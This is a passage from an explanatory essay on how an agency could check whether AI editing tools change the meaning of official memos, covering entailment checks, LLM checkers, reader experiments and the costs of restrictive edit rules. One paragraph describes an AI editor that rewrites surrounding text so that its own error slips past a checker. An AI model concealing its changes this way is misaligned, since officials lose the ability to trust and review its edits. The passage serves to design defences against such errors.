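An entailment model compares meaning instead, by predicting whether one passage must be true if another is. The software has to run the model in both directions. Suppose the draft says staff reports "suggest" that a fault caused the delays, and the edited version says they "show" it. If the reports show it, they also suggest it, so a test from the edited version to the draft would find no problem. A test from the draft to the edited version would reveal the change, because evidence can suggest a cause without showing it.

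A general-purpose language model can make the same comparison if it receives precise instructions. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) used one to check edits in an experiment on polished scientific papers. The checker accepted an edit only if it kept "the same claims with the same strength and scope", with no change to a hedge, number, citation or attribution. It also had to reject edits that turned an aim into an achievement. The software checked each polished paragraph separately and kept the original wording of any that failed. An agency could use nearly the same arrangement.

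The accuracy of such checks depends on what they are meant to detect. In *Beyond the Chat*, GPT-4 labelled whether each of its own edits added new information. The researchers labelled 200 of the edits without seeing GPT-4's answers and agreed with it on 97.5%. The five disagreements were borderline cases, such as an advertising phrase about a "dream vacation". Changes in how strongly a claim is stated are much harder to judge. The people whom Belem and colleagues consulted about certainty often disagreed with one another, so no checker could match them all.

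*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) describes two further difficulties. Earlier research found that ChatGPT had particular trouble classifying conditional causal claims softened by a hedge, such as "if the form fails, more applications may be late". Detecting a new hedge also doesn't show whether it is a mistake, because the hedge may correct an exaggerated claim or introduce a doubt that the evidence doesn't support. This second difficulty matters less under a style-only rule, because the official is responsible for weakening a claim that is too strong. The checker can therefore reject any change of strength without deciding whether the change was correct.

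An AI can also make its own mistake harder to detect. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) imagines an editor that changes "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent" and rewrites the rest of the passage to match. The passage is then consistent, so a checker that looks for awkward joins may miss the error. The researchers tested a prompt that gave the checker a list of commitments it had to protect. For the official's paragraph, the list might include "the panel has a choice", "only faults in the form count" and "nobody has estimated the cost". With that list, the checker would have a good chance of catching the comma before "which".

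The software should always compare the edited text with the official's first draft, not with the previous version. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content by the end. The jobs involved far more than polishing, but the errors were sparse, severe and cumulative, and comparing each version only with the one before it is most likely to miss errors of that kind.

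Even a fairly accurate checker would leave work for people. In a hypothetical example, an agency's tool makes 1,000 edits, 20 of which change the meaning. A checker that catches 90% of those changes but also flags 5% of the harmless edits would flag 18 real changes and 49 harmless edits, and miss two changes. Reviewing 67 edits is much less work than reviewing 1,000, but nearly three-quarters of the warnings would be false, and officials may start to dismiss them.

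Even a perfectly accurate checker would approve the "funded 15" edit, because the original and edited versions are logically equivalent.

### Comparing readers' conclusions

To find out whether "funded 15" matters, the agency has to run its own experiment comparing how readers respond to the draft and to the AI's version. Each reader should see only one version, because seeing both would reveal what the test is about.

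In *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, Agrawal and Carpuat (2023) used reading-comprehension questions to test texts that people or software had simplified. Even with the best system trained on example simplifications, readers marked at least 14% of the questions as unanswerable from the simplified text. Simplification removes much more than polishing does, so a grammar tool should do far better. The method is still useful because it detects missing information without anyone deciding which edits count as substantive.

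Comprehension questions test what a text says. To test its influence, the agency also needs questions about judgments. For the example, it could ask:

- Which late applications may the panel consider?
- How strong were last year's late applications, from 0 to 100?
- Would you approve a second deadline?

Different answers to the first question would show that the comma or another edit had changed the meaning. To isolate the effect of style, the agency should undo every edit that changes a claim before running the test. If readers of "funded 15" still rated the applications more highly than readers of "turned down 45", wording alone would have caused the difference, an effect that none of the other three methods measures.

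The drawback is that this test needs many readers. If ratings of a memo varied as much as the confidence ratings Röttger and colleagues collected, a test with ten readers per version would have a margin of error of about 21 points. The agency would then need roughly 360 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift. No agency will recruit that many for a routine recommendation, and a tribunal couldn't show a confidential draft to strangers.

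Testing the tool makes more sense than testing each memo. The agency could take 50 old recommendations that are safe to share and collect 20 ratings of each draft and 20 of each edited text. The resulting 1,000 ratings of drafts and 1,000 of edited texts would be enough to detect an average shift of about 3 points if each rating came from a different reader. An average shift near zero wouldn't prove that the tool is neutral in every case, because a boost for one applicant could cancel out harm to another. The agency should also recruit raters who know something about grants, as the director does.

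Using language models as readers would cost less than using people, but the simulated reviewers that Li and colleagues studied seemed to favour AI prose more than human experts did. A model could help choose which edits to test on people, but it can't replace human readers.

### What the restrictions cost

A tool that fixes only listed errors leaves long, confusing sentences as they are. When Karpo and Chernodub gave models larger batches, precision rose but an automatic measure of fluency fell, because the models left more awkward phrasing alone. Unedited clumsy sentences can also affect the decision, since a director can misread them. This restriction would most disadvantage officials who write in a second language.

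Limited tools can still be useful. In an earlier experiment in *Beyond the Chat*, people had five minutes to correct and customise an email. Those who worked without AI left an average of 12.9 typos, grammatical errors and informal phrases, compared with 7.0 for those whose editor underlined such problems and suggested replacements. The suggestions covered tone as well as typos, so a spelling-only tool would have helped less.

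Review takes time too. The participants who checked facts needed an average of 44 seconds per fact. At that rate, 30 edits would take 22 minutes, which might be longer than the official would have spent polishing the text by hand. But most edits don't need a web search, and an official can approve "received" at a glance. The official would spend most of the time on edits that change a phrase without correcting a clear error, and a narrow list of permitted edits prevents most of those.

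An agency could limit the drawbacks of the strictest rule by applying it only where the wording creates rights or duties. In the example, the AI would correct only spelling in the two sentences about what the panel may consider and whom it may charge, and would polish the rest subject to review. The AI then couldn't change "may" or add the comma. But "turned down 45" is in the background section, where the AI would have the most freedom, so the arrangement protects the panel's powers better than it protects the director's impression of the applicants.
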